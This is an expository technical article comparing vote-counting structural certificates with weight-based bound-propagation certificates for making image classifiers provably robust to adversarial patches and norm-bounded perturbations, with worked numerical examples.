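# Structural certificates versus bound-propagation certificates for neural networks

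## What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind to a given input can alter a neural network's prediction. Researchers have developed certificates mainly for image classifiers, networks that take in a picture and return a label, because these have a well-documented weakness. An attacker who knows the network can usually make it mislabel a picture through changes too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Other attacks are plainly visible, such as an adversarial patch, a confined region of an image in which the attacker can set every pixel freely. A physical patch can be a sticker, and a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision model classify it as a speed limit sign.

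There are two main ways to prove robustness. A structural certificate is based on which parts of the picture each of many partial predictions depends on and how the system combines those predictions. A bound-propagation certificate is based on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Why defences needed proofs

The early defences against adversarial patches were filters that cleaned the image before the network classified it. Pixel values tend to jump sharply inside a patch, so local gradient smoothing (LGS; Naseer et al., 2019) dims each pixel according to how abruptly the image changes there. Digital watermarking (DW; Hayes, 2018) blanks out dense regions where the network's error is unusually sensitive to the pixels. Both had good published results.

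*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested the two filters on ImageNet with an attack that repeatedly adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the network's error. Against a 42×42 patch, about 2% of the image, LGS kept 78% accuracy when the attack did not account for the filter and 14% when it did. With a 60×60 patch, LGS's accuracy fell from 71% to 3%. DW's fell from 56% to 13% with the smaller patch and from 45% to 5% with the larger.

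Simple methods broke both defenses. For LGS, the researchers included the smoothing step when they computed which way to change each pixel. DW contains a step with no usable gradient, so they computed the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged, which was accurate enough for the attack to work. They also restricted the patch to the corners of the image, a limit that a real attacker would not face.

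Stronger attacks had already broken most heuristic defences against changes to the whole image, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes. Testing a defence against an attack shows only that this attack failed. Testing every possible attack is infeasible, because a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 colour image has 784 possible positions and, at each one, roughly 10^180 possible fillings with 8-bit colours.

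A defence without a certificate can still hold up fairly well against attacks designed to defeat it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences for networks that locate people in images. Attacks tailored to the defence bypassed many of them, including LGS, but were less effective against one named PAD. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients, though a better attack could still succeed. PAD also outscored the certified defences in the same benchmark. Against one standard attack, it kept average precision (a detection score) above 80% with one to three patches in the scene, while two certified defences scored between 68% and 72% with one or two patches. A certified defence may score lower against known attacks, but its guarantee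 also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

### The threat model

Every certificate starts from a threat model, the exact set of changes the attacker may make, because no guarantee can hold against an attacker who may replace the whole picture. Here x is the original picture, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, and A(x) is the set of all pictures x′ that the attacker may turn it into. Most of the literature uses one of four choices of A(x).

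| Threat model | A(x) in symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | {x′ : x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z, P ∈ 𝒫} | Any pixel values inside one region, no change outside it |
| ℓ∞ | {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} | Every pixel value may move, each by at most ε |
| ℓ2 | {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε} | Every pixel value may move, with total Euclidean length at most ε |
| ℓ0 (sparse) | {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ ρ} | At most ρ pixels change, anywhere and by any amount |

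In the patch row, P is a grid of zeros and ones whose ones mark the patch, 𝒫 contains every position the patch may take, z is any picture, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch is usually a square of fixed size. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. For ℓ0, *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) counts a pixel once however many of its colour channels change, whereas some earlier work counted each channel separately.

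A certificate for one of these sets sometimes covers another. An m×m patch changes at most m² pixels, so a patch attack is a special case of a sparse attack, and a sparse certificate with ρ = m² covers it, as Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. This is a wasteful way to certify against patches, because the certificate must also hold when the m² changed pixels are scattered across the image. A certificate against square patches also covers a patch of any other shape that fits inside the square. But an ℓ∞ certificate with a small ε does not protect against a patch, which may turn a black pixel white.

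The attacker's only restriction is that the input must be in A(x). The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who knows the network's design and all its weights.

### The margin and the claim

A classifier computes a score for each possible class and returns the class with the highest one. Let y be the correct class and k any rival. The margin over k is the score of y minus the score of k:

m_k(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_k(x′)

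In a system that decides by vote, the scores are vote counts. As long as all the margins are positive the answer is y. A certificate for x is then a proof that

m_k(x′) > 0 for every x′ in A(x) and every k ≠ y.

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of certification methods, treat certification as a minimisation problem, in which one finds the smallest margin that any allowed change to the input can produce and checks that it is above zero. A positive lower bound on that margin is enough, and no attack has to be run.

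A robustness certificate applies to one input and one threat model. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign implies nothing about the next photograph of the same sign, and a proof for a 5×5 patch does not cover a 6×6 patch or two 5×5 patches. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin et al., 2023) observes that most defences certify against a single patch of about 2% of the image, while an attacker on a real road could put up several, and a patch fills more of the camera's view as the car approaches.

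Once a system is in use, the picture it receives may already carry a patch. If the check succeeds on that picture, every picture that differs from it by at most one patch gets the same answer, including the clean original. But the check may never succeed on a patched picture. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that for existing defences that hide parts of the image, the check cannot succeed when the patch has fooled the underlying network. Hiding the patch restores the original answer, which differs from the answer on the full picture, and the check requires the two to match. The defence still returns the right label, but the recipient cannot tell that it is right. Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert to close this gap, and report 35.1% on their measure of certified accuracy for patched inputs, on ImageNet with a 16-pixel patch.

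Some patch defences offer certified detection, which guarantees that a patch cannot change the answer without triggering an alert. An attacker can still prevent the system from answering by triggering alerts constantly. Certified recovery is a stronger guarantee that the system returns the correct label despite the patch.

### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the method also produces a certificate, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. The definition requires correctness because a network can be provably robust on an input that it misclassifies.

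The accuracy that remains against the best possible attacker lies between clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Users would most like to know this number, but it is usually impossible to compute. Running an actual attack gives an upper estimate, because a stronger attack might do more damage, and certified accuracy gives a lower limit. For their certified networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Chiang and colleagues report 92.9% clean accuracy, 66.1% accuracy under attack with a 5×5 patch, and 62.0% certified accuracy against the same patch size. The accuracy against a perfect attacker is therefore between about 62% and 66%. This range is approximate because the accuracy under attack was measured on 400 random images.

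Certified accuracy is hard to interpret without the size of the attack it covers. Cohen and colleagues certify 49% of ImageNet test images against ℓ2 changes of size up to 0.5, and 12% against changes of size up to 3.0. The 12% comes from a different network, tuned for larger changes, which has a clean accuracy of 44%, compared with 67% for the first.

### Soundness and completeness

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that never certifies anything is sound but has a certified accuracy of zero. A complete method also decides every claim, given enough time, so if it finishes without finding a proof, an adversarial example exists.

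When an incomplete method fails to certify an input, the input may or may not be safe. Suppose the method computes that the smallest margin is at least −2. The true smallest margin might be −2, in which case an attack exists, or +3, in which case the input is safe but the bound was too loose to show it. Incompleteness therefore lowers certified accuracy but does not invalidate any certificate the method issues.

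Most practical methods are incomplete because deciding exactly whether an attack of a given size can change a neural network's prediction is NP-complete. Every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues also cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the attack size that the network truly withstands.

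### Certainty and statistical confidence

Some certificates are deterministic, meaning they hold with certainty. Others hold with confidence 1 − α, where α is a small number that the user picks in advance, such as 0.001.

Statistical certificates come mostly from randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input, returns the most common answer, and uses the vote shares to certify it. Cohen and colleagues add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The size of their certified region depends on how often the network would return each class over all possible noise, which no one can compute exactly for a neural network. They estimate it from samples instead, and an unlucky sample can make the estimate too favourable. Levine and Feizi's 2019 method for sparse attacks has the same difficulty because it hides all but a few randomly chosen pixels, and on MNIST there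 are about 4 × 10^73 ways to keep 45 pixels out of 784.

Their 2020 method for patches keeps a whole column or square block of neighbouring pixels instead. An MNIST image has only 28 columns or 784 blocks to try, so the system can classify all of them and count the results exactly, which makes the certificate deterministic. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) also presents a deterministic certificate, for sparse attacks, and compares it with the sampling methods.

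The confidence level refers to the random draws made during certification. α is the largest acceptable chance that those draws produce a certificate for an input that an attacker could break, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the certificate is correct, every attack in the threat model fails. Certifying 10,000 inputs at α = 0.001 produces at most ten false certificates on average.

### Where the proof comes from

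A structural proof and a bound-propagation proof can establish the same claim about the same image, but they use different evidence. A structural proof depends on which partial predictions the attacker's change can reach and how the system combines them, typically by counting votes. It treats the network that produced the votes as a black box, although the weights still matter because they determine how good the votes are. A bound-propagation proof works through the weights layer by layer, carrying a range of possible values from the input to the output scores.

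Xiang and colleagues surveyed 17 certified patch defences and sorted their techniques into bound propagation, small receptive fields and masking. A receptive field is the region of the input that can influence a given internal feature or partial prediction, and keeping it small limits how many predictions a patch can affect. Masking means covering parts of the picture so that at least one cover hides the whole patch. Small receptive fields and masking are structural techniques because neither proof requires inspecting the weights. A few of the defences combine them.

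Only one of the 17 defences, by Chiang and colleagues, used bound propagation. It was also the first certified defence against patches. This count is not enough to judge bound propagation in general, because the survey covers only patches, and researchers first developed bound propagation for ℓ∞ and similar attacks that may touch every pixel.

Cohen and colleagues' proof for smoothing with random noise depends on how much the noise around the original picture overlaps with the noise around the altered one. It is not a bound-propagation certificate, because the theorem assumes nothing about the network and the proof doesn't use its weights. It is not a structural certificate either, because every noisy copy contains every pixel, so the attack could affect any vote. Versions that hide pixels, like those of Levine and Feizi, are structural, because a copy that contains none of the attacked pixels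 must get the same vote as before.

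## The case for structural certificates: counting the votes an attacker can reach

A structural certificate needs the maximum number of partial predictions an attack can reach and a margin too wide for that many changes to overturn. Levine and Feizi (2020) derive both for patches with a counting proof a few lines long.

### Voting on columns

Levine and Feizi's most successful version, column smoothing, hides the whole picture except a vertical band s pixels wide and runs a neural network on what is left. Researchers call this hiding ablation and the network the base classifier. Each ablated copy yields one vote. A picture w pixels wide has w bands, one starting at each column, because a band that runs off the right edge continues from the left. The system returns the class with the most votes. Hidden pixels get a value that no real colour has, so the network can tell a hidden pixel from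 a black one. Levine and Feizi train the network on ablated pictures.

Now place a patch m pixels wide on the picture, with its left edge at column i. A band that starts at column x covers columns x to x + s − 1. It touches the patch only if x is at least i − s + 1 and at most i + m − 1, and m + s − 1 starting columns meet both conditions. So a patch affects at most

Δ = m + s − 1

votes, wherever it sits. The other bands contain the same pixels before and after the attack, so the base classifier gives the same answers on them.

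Let n_c be the number of votes for class c, and let y be the true class. An attacker can change at most Δ votes. Each changed vote reduces the margin n_y − n_c by at most two, which happens when it moves from y to c. The prediction therefore stays y if n_y − n_c > 2Δ for every other class c.

A margin of exactly 2Δ may end in a tie. Levine and Feizi settle ties by label order, returning the class with the smaller index, so a tie does no harm when the true class comes first in the list. When a rival comes first, the true class needs one vote more. The theorem covers both cases. If

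n_c ≥ n_c′ + 1[c > c′] + 2(m + s − 1) for every rival c′,

then the system returns c for every picture that differs from the original only inside an m×m patch. The term 1[c > c′] is 1 when c has the larger index and 0 otherwise.

Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 bands. With bands 4 pixels wide and a 5×5 patch, Δ is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, and the margin needed is 16. Suppose 25 bands vote for the true class, 5 for the strongest rival and 2 for neither. The margin is 20, so the theorem certifies the picture. A 9×9 patch reaches 12 bands, which raises the margin needed to 24, so a margin of 20 is no longer enough. The attacker might move 12 votes from the true class to the rival, changing the count from 25 to 5 into 13 to 17. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify against a patch 14 pixels wide, because it reaches 17 of the 32 bands.

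A wider band shows the base classifier more of the image, but every extra pixel of width adds two to the required margin. Levine and Feizi got their best certificates with a width of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on MNIST. The best width hardly depended on the patch size, so one trained network can serve for many patch sizes, with only the threshold in the final comparison changing.

The base classifier votes for every class whose score passes a threshold, so a band may vote for several classes or none. The proof still works because a single band adds either 0 or 1 to each class's count. Allowing bands to abstain raised the best certified accuracy from 22% to 53% on MNIST, where a narrow band is often entirely black and a forced vote would go to an arbitrary class. It made little difference on CIFAR-10.

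### Checking each patch position separately

The theorem has to allow for a patch that lands on Δ bands that all voted for the true class, but a particular image may have no position where this can happen.

An image might get 22 votes for the true class, 8 for a rival and 2 abstentions, with the same 5×5 patch. The margin is 14, two short of the 16 that the global rule requires. But if the 8 rival votes are evenly spaced, one in every four bands, then any 8 neighbouring bands include exactly two rival votes and at most six votes for the true class. Wherever the patch goes, the true class keeps at least 16 votes. The rival keeps 6 and can reach at most 14 by gaining all 8 affected votes. The true class therefore wins at every patch position, so the image can be certified even though it fails the global rule.

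Whether the check passes depends on how the votes are arranged as well as on the totals. If the 8 rival votes sit side by side, the patch can land on 8 bands that all voted for the true class. That leaves 14 votes for the true class against a possible 16 for the rival, and the check fails.

In *Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) state the sharper check as a requirement that, at each patch position, the margin among the votes the patch cannot reach exceeds the number of votes it can reach. They also prove that any picture that passes the global rule passes this check. The total margin is the sum of the margins inside and outside the patch's reach, and the margin inside cannot exceed the number of votes there, so a total above 2Δ leaves more than Δ outside.

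Checking every position adds little work. The network runs only once per picture, and a table of running totals gives the vote count inside every rectangular window without summing each one separately. On the same trained model, this sharper check typically raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points. Defences that check each position include PatchGuard, Clipped BagNet, and Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert.

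Checking by position also helps when combining several voting classifiers. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) combines three of Levine and Feizi's classifiers, which vote on columns, rows and square blocks respectively, and returns the label that most of the three choose. Suppose a patch near the left edge could overturn only the column classifier, and a patch near the top could overturn only the row classifier. Neither classifier can certify the picture alone, but no single patch overturns both, so at least two of the three always keep the original label. For each patch position, the paper's method, MajorCert, finds the labels an attacker could make each classifier return, then checks that the original label wins in every combination.

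### Keeping the true label among the first k

Some systems return several labels, such as a shopping app that shows the closest matches to a photograph. A top-k certificate guarantees that the true label stays among the first k. To certify this, PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet both check, for each rival label, whether it could at least tie with the true label if it alone received every affected vote. They issue a certificate when fewer than k rivals could.

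*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the older check counts the same votes more than once. In its example, 9 of 17 ablated copies vote panda, 4 vote dog and 4 vote cat, and a patch can reach 3 of the panda votes. Panda keeps 6. Dog and cat could each reach 7 by taking all 3 votes, so the older check can't rule out panda falling to third place. But raising both dog and cat to 6 would take 4 votes, and the attacker has only 3, so panda stays in the top two.

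Their system, CostCert, turns this into a formula. Let v_y be the votes for label y that the patch cannot reach, y₀ the true label, and a the number of rivals already level with it or ahead on those votes. To push y₀ out of the first k places, the attacker needs k − a more rivals to draw level, and the cheapest choice is the ones with the most votes already. The cost is

C = Σ (v_y₀ − v_y), summed over those k − a rivals.

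The certificate holds if C is larger than Δ at every patch position. With k = 1, this condition is the same as the check by position. Sorting the classes by votes is enough to check the condition, so there is no need to try every way to distribute the attacker's votes, which would be infeasible with 1,000 classes.

The difference grows with the patch size. Zhou and colleagues used bands 19 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide, so a 96-pixel patch reaches 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 of the 224 bands. That leaves at most 110 safe votes for the true label. Even a rival with no votes could reach 114, so the older check counts every rival as able to overtake the true label and certifies nothing below k = 1,000 on ImageNet. But raising just two rivals to 110 votes each would take 220 votes, and the attacker controls only 114. CostCert can therefore certify a unanimous vote for k = 2. In the experiments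 with k at 5 and 10, it certified between 30% and 57% of test images at this patch size.

### Blocks and scattered pixels

Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks. An s×s block overlaps an m×m patch from (m + s − 1)² starting positions, so the patch can affect that many votes, and there is one vote per pixel. The same theorem holds with Δ = (m + s − 1)². Columns gave somewhat better certificates than blocks, though the difference was small on CIFAR-10, and columns also need far fewer copies.

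Neither shape helps against a sparse attacker, who may change ρ pixels anywhere. Eight altered pixels spaced four columns apart would put one inside every band of width 4. For such attacks, their 2019 method keeps q pixels chosen at random across the picture and hides the rest. Here Δ is a probability, the chance that a copy contains at least one altered pixel. In a picture of h×w pixels it is

Δ = 1 − C(hw − ρ, q) / C(hw, q),

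where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When q and ρ are small, this is close to qρ/hw. The attacker can change the base classifier's answer on at most a share Δ of the copies, so a class that holds more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes keeps its majority.

Scattering the visible pixels wastes most of this budget when the attack is a patch. Levine and Feizi give the example of an 8×8 picture with a 3×3 patch and four visible pixels. If the four are chosen independently, the chance that at least one falls inside the patch is 0.463. If they form a 2×2 block, only 16 of the 64 possible blocks touch the patch, so the chance is 0.25. The same formulas, applied to a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, show how much more of the picture a block or band can reveal for the same risk.

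| Ablation | Visible pixels per copy | Possible copies | Share a 5×5 patch can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column, 4 wide | 128 | 32 | 25% |
| Block, 12×12 | 144 | 1,024 | 25% |
| Scattered pixels | 11 | about 3 × 10²⁵ | 24% |

A network that classifies from 128 neighbouring pixels is far more accurate than one that classifies from 11 scattered pixels, so the true class gets more votes.

Because there are few bands, every vote can be counted, which also allows a looser voting rule. A method that samples its copies usually estimates only the leading class's share and assumes that all the other votes could belong to one rival, so the leading class needs a share of 0.5 + Δ. Suppose 20 of the 32 bands vote for the true class, 3 for the strongest rival, and 9 abstain. The true class has 62.5% of the votes, less than the 75% needed under the sampling rule. The exact count gives it a margin of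 17 votes over the rival, which is enough for a certificate however ties are broken. Levine and Feizi run the network 32 times to get this count, while the sampling method runs it 10,000 to 100,000 times.

### Counting what a patch reaches inside a network

A network can also produce many local predictions in a single run. A convolutional network computes a grid of features, each from a limited region of the image, then combines them into one score per class. A patch can reach more cells of the grid when their receptive fields are wider.

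Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *PatchGuard*, give the count. Let r be the width of the receptive field and t the stride, the distance in pixels between neighbouring fields. A patch m pixels wide reaches at most

⌈(m + r − 1) / t⌉

cells along each side of the grid, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The reasoning is the same as for bands, except that fields start only every t pixels. With t = 1 and a field as wide as the band, the formula gives m + s − 1 again.

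BagNet-17, one of the networks they use, has fields 17 pixels wide and a stride of 8, and turns a 224×224 picture into a grid of 26×26 cells. For a 32×32 patch the formula gives (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6, so the patch reaches at most 6×6 = 36 of the 676 cells. BagNet-17 is based on the standard ResNet-50, whose fields are 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole picture. BagNet gets its small fields by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters, which mix neighbouring positions, with 1×1 filters, which do not.

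Limiting the number of cells an attacker can affect is not enough, because an ordinary network averages the cells' raw scores, which have no upper limit. If 640 untouched cells each favour the true class by one point, a single affected cell with a score of 1,000 for a rival class outweighs them all. Xiang and colleagues saw the same effect when they attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of each ImageNet picture. The share of cells that pointed to a wrong class rose from 60% to 84%, but the network misclassified 99.9% of the pictures because the attack had created a few extremely large scores. A certificate therefore needs a way of combining cells that caps each cell's contribution, which the literature calls secure aggregation.

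Clipped BagNet squeezes every score into the range from −1 to 1 before adding. An affected cell can then favour a rival class by at most 2, so with 36 affected cells the true class must lead by more than 72 among the other cells. BagCert uses a step function to turn every score into a vote of 0 or 1. An affected cell can then favour a rival by at most 1, and the lead needed among the other cells is 36. The step function has no useful gradient, so Metzen and Yatsura replace it with a smooth curve to compute gradients in training. This lets them train the network directly for a wide voting margin.

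PatchGuard masks cells after setting negative scores to zero, since otherwise a patch could give the true class an unlimited negative score. For each class, it finds the window of cells (6×6 in the example) that holds the most evidence for that class, deletes it and adds up the rest. Suppose a rival class c has evidence t_c outside the patch's reach, and the patch creates evidence e for it. The deleted window holds at least e, because the window the patch can reach was one of the candidates. No patch can therefore raise the rival's remaining total above t_c + e − e = t_c.

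The true class does worse under masking because the patch can erase its evidence in one window, and the defence then deletes the remaining window with the most evidence for that class. The certificate holds if the true class still beats every rival at every patch position. In the earlier vote of 22 to 8 with evenly spaced rivals, masked counting leaves at least 10 votes for the true class and at most 6 for the rival.

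Unlike plain voting, masking requires the defender to choose a window size before seeing any picture, and the proof does not cover a patch that extends beyond the window. In a voting system, the assumed patch size affects only the certificate, not the answer. Xiang and colleagues found that overestimating the size of a small patch reduced clean accuracy by less than a percentage point on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but Zhou and colleagues found that the loss became severe with much larger patches.

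### Agreement between masked copies

Other defences hide a small part of the picture and leave the rest visible, as the survey by Xiang and colleagues describes. Minority Reports slides a mask large enough to cover the patch over every position and classifies each masked copy. If the copies agree, it returns their label, and otherwise it raises an alert. Suppose every masked copy of the clean picture gets the correct label. After an attack, one mask still covers the whole patch, so that copy is identical to the clean picture under the same mask and gets the correct label. The copies therefore can't all agree on a wrong label, and the attack either triggers an alert or fails. PatchCleanser adds a second mask to recover the correct label, which is guaranteed if the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. When the first mask covers the patch, every second mask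 gives the correct label. When the first mask misses the patch and the copy gets a wrong label, some second mask covers the patch and restores the correct one, and the disagreement exposes the error. These proofs don't count votes, but like the vote-counting proofs they depend only on which copies contain altered pixels.

### Why the weights drop out

Levine and Feizi's theorem holds for any base classifier, as long as each vote depends only on the visible band. A defender can therefore switch to a better network and keep the proof. Zhou and colleagues did this when they replaced the earlier convolutional network with a vision transformer of 86.6 million weights. Every additional band that the new network classifies correctly widens the margin, so progress in ordinary image classification carries over to the certificates.

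The check is exact because it only adds whole numbers. It uses no approximation that could loosen as the network gets deeper, and with 32 bands it needs no sampling. When Levine and Feizi estimated the votes by sampling, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by nearly seven points. Given only a single classifier's votes, the check by position is also as sharp as possible, apart from ties, because whenever it fails, some reassignment of the affected votes would change the answer.

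Metzen and Yatsura define the cells that a patch can reach as those whose value could change for some picture, some patch and some setting of the weights. This set does not depend on the network's actual weights, so retraining changes how the network votes but not how many votes a patch can reach. Knowing every weight does not help an attacker, because the proof already assumes that the attacker fully controls the reachable votes. Those include votes that no real patch could change, which is the main source of slack in the method.

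## The case for bound propagation: bounding what the weights can output

Bound propagation uses the weights to bound what an attacker can do, whereas a vote count allows for changes that no real attack could make. The method starts with the range of values that the threat model allows for each pixel, computes the resulting range of every neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges for the second layer, and continues to the output scores.

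Most of this work concerns ℓ∞ attacks of size ε, so a pixel value x starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε. Patches and sparse changes need different starting sets.

### Interval bounds

Most networks in this literature alternate linear layers with ReLU layers. In a linear layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the results and a constant. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

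Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one lower and one upper number for each neuron. Suppose the inputs x of a linear layer z = Wx + b lie between l and u. A neuron takes its smallest value when its positive weights multiply the lower ends and its negative weights multiply the upper ends. Its largest value comes from the opposite pairing:

lower(z) = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper(z) = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ is W with its negative weights set to zero, and W⁻ is W with its positive weights set to zero. For example, if a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1, its value lies between 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies the ReLU to both ends, and [−2, 3] becomes [0, 3].

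Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the linear rule in terms of the midpoint μ and half-width r of each range. The new midpoint is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Computing all the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

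At the output, the picture gets a certificate if

lower(f_y) > upper(f_k) for every rival class k,

where f_y is the score of the true class.

### What intervals leave out

A network with two inputs is enough to show where interval bounds lose precision. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use one in which x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and the first layer computes

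y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Let the margin of the true class over its only rival be y₁ + y₂ + 3. The interval rules bound y₁ and y₂ to [−2, 2] each, so their sum lies in [−4, 4] and the margin in [−1, 7]. Because the lower bound on the margin is negative, these bounds do not certify the prediction.

But x₂ cancels out of the sum, so the margin equals 2x₁ + 3. This lies between 1 and 5, so no allowed input can change the answer. A method that keeps the margin as a linear function of the inputs finds this range and issues the certificate.

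The interval margin of −1 requires y₁ and y₂ to be −2 at the same time, but y₁ = −2 only if x₂ = −1, and y₂ = −2 only if x₂ = +1. Each range is exact on its own, but IBP doesn't track that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs. The pairs (y₁, y₂) that the network can produce form a diamond of area 8 inside the square of area 16 that IBP allows, so half of that square is unreachable.

The final comparison between classes can lose precision in the same way. Suppose the true class's score is 2y₁ + y₂ + 3 and the rival's is y₁, which gives the same margin as before. IBP puts the true class's score no lower than −3 and the rival's no higher than 2, so its lower bound on the margin is −5. Gowal and colleagues subtract the two formulas first and bound only the result, y₁ + y₂ + 3, which improves the bound to −1. The certificate still fails because this bound does not account for the dependence between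 y₁ and y₂.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation passes bounds through the network as linear functions instead of single numbers. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this adds no error across a chain of linear layers. In a ReLU network, all of the error therefore comes from the ReLUs. The best-known version is CROWN (2018).

How CROWN treats a ReLU depends on the range [l, u] of its input z. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0. Researchers call such neurons stable, and linear functions describe them exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and its graph has a bend that no single line can follow. CROWN encloses the graph between two lines:

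αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1, since such a line never goes above the graph. For a range of [−2, 2], the upper line is z/2 + 1, which is too high by 1 at z = 0. For [−1, 1], it is too high by only ½ there, so tighter ranges in the middle of a network lead to tighter bounds at its output.

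The calculation then runs backward from the margin to the input. It starts with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each unstable ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. It then substitutes the formula of the linear layer before it, and repeats until only input pixels remain. The result is a function a·x + c that is never above the true margin. Its smallest value over an ℓ∞ attack on the picture x̂ is

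a·x̂ − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + c.

The effect of α shows up if ReLUs follow the first layer of the example. Let z₁ = ReLU(y₁), z₂ = ReLU(y₂) and z₃ = ReLU(x₁ + 1), and let the margin be z₁ + z₂ − z₃ + 1.5. The input of z₃ lies between 0 and 2, so this neuron is stable and equals x₁ + 1. The other two are unstable. Interval bounds give a margin of at least 0 + 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so they don't certify. With the same slope α for both unstable neurons, the backward calculation gives

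margin ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + 1) + 1.5 = (2α − 1)x₁ + 0.5.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the smallest value is again −0.5. With α = ½, the x₁ term disappears and the bound is +0.5, which is the true minimum.

The original CROWN picks each slope by a fixed rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly shifting each slope α in the direction that raises the lower bound while keeping α between 0 and 1. Any slopes in that range give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without risking a false certificate.

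CROWN also needs a range for every unstable neuron before it can draw the lines. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a quick IBP pass finds the stable neurons, a separate backward pass tightens the range of each unstable one, and a last pass bounds the margin. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, skips the middle step and uses the interval ranges as they are.

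### Splitting a problem that the bounds leave open

Choosing good slopes is not always enough to certify a safe network. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are the same as before, but the margin is 2.5 − z₁ − z₂. Both ReLUs now have negative coefficients, so the bound uses only their upper lines and there is no α to adjust. The resulting bound is 0.5 − x₁, which can be as low as −0.5. The true minimum is +0.5, so the network is safe, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

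Branch and bound settles such problems by dividing them into cases. For a ReLU network, this usually means picking an unstable neuron and treating its on and off states separately, because the ReLU is linear in each. The example takes two splits to settle.

| Case | Margin in this case | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 2.5 − z₁ − z₂ | −0.5 |
| y₁ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − z₂ | +0.5 |
| y₁ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − y₁ − z₂ | −0.5 |
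| y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − y₁ | +0.5 |
| y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − y₁ − y₂ | +0.5 |

The case y₁ ≤ 0 has a positive bound after one split. The case y₁ ≥ 0 needs a second split, after which both halves have positive bounds. These cases cover every possible input, so the picture is certified.

Each split also limits which inputs a case contains, and using this limit can tighten the bounds. β-CROWN builds it into the backward calculation. Suppose the lower bound in the case y₁ ≥ 0 is the function y₁ + 1, whose minimum over all the original inputs is −1. Subtracting βy₁ for any β ≥ 0 never raises the function within this case, so y₁ + 1 − βy₁ is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 1 it equals 1 everywhere. β-CROWN searches for good values of β by gradient ascent, as it does for α. Earlier verifiers solved a separate optimisation problem, a linear program, for each case. β-CROWN needs only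 matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these steps.

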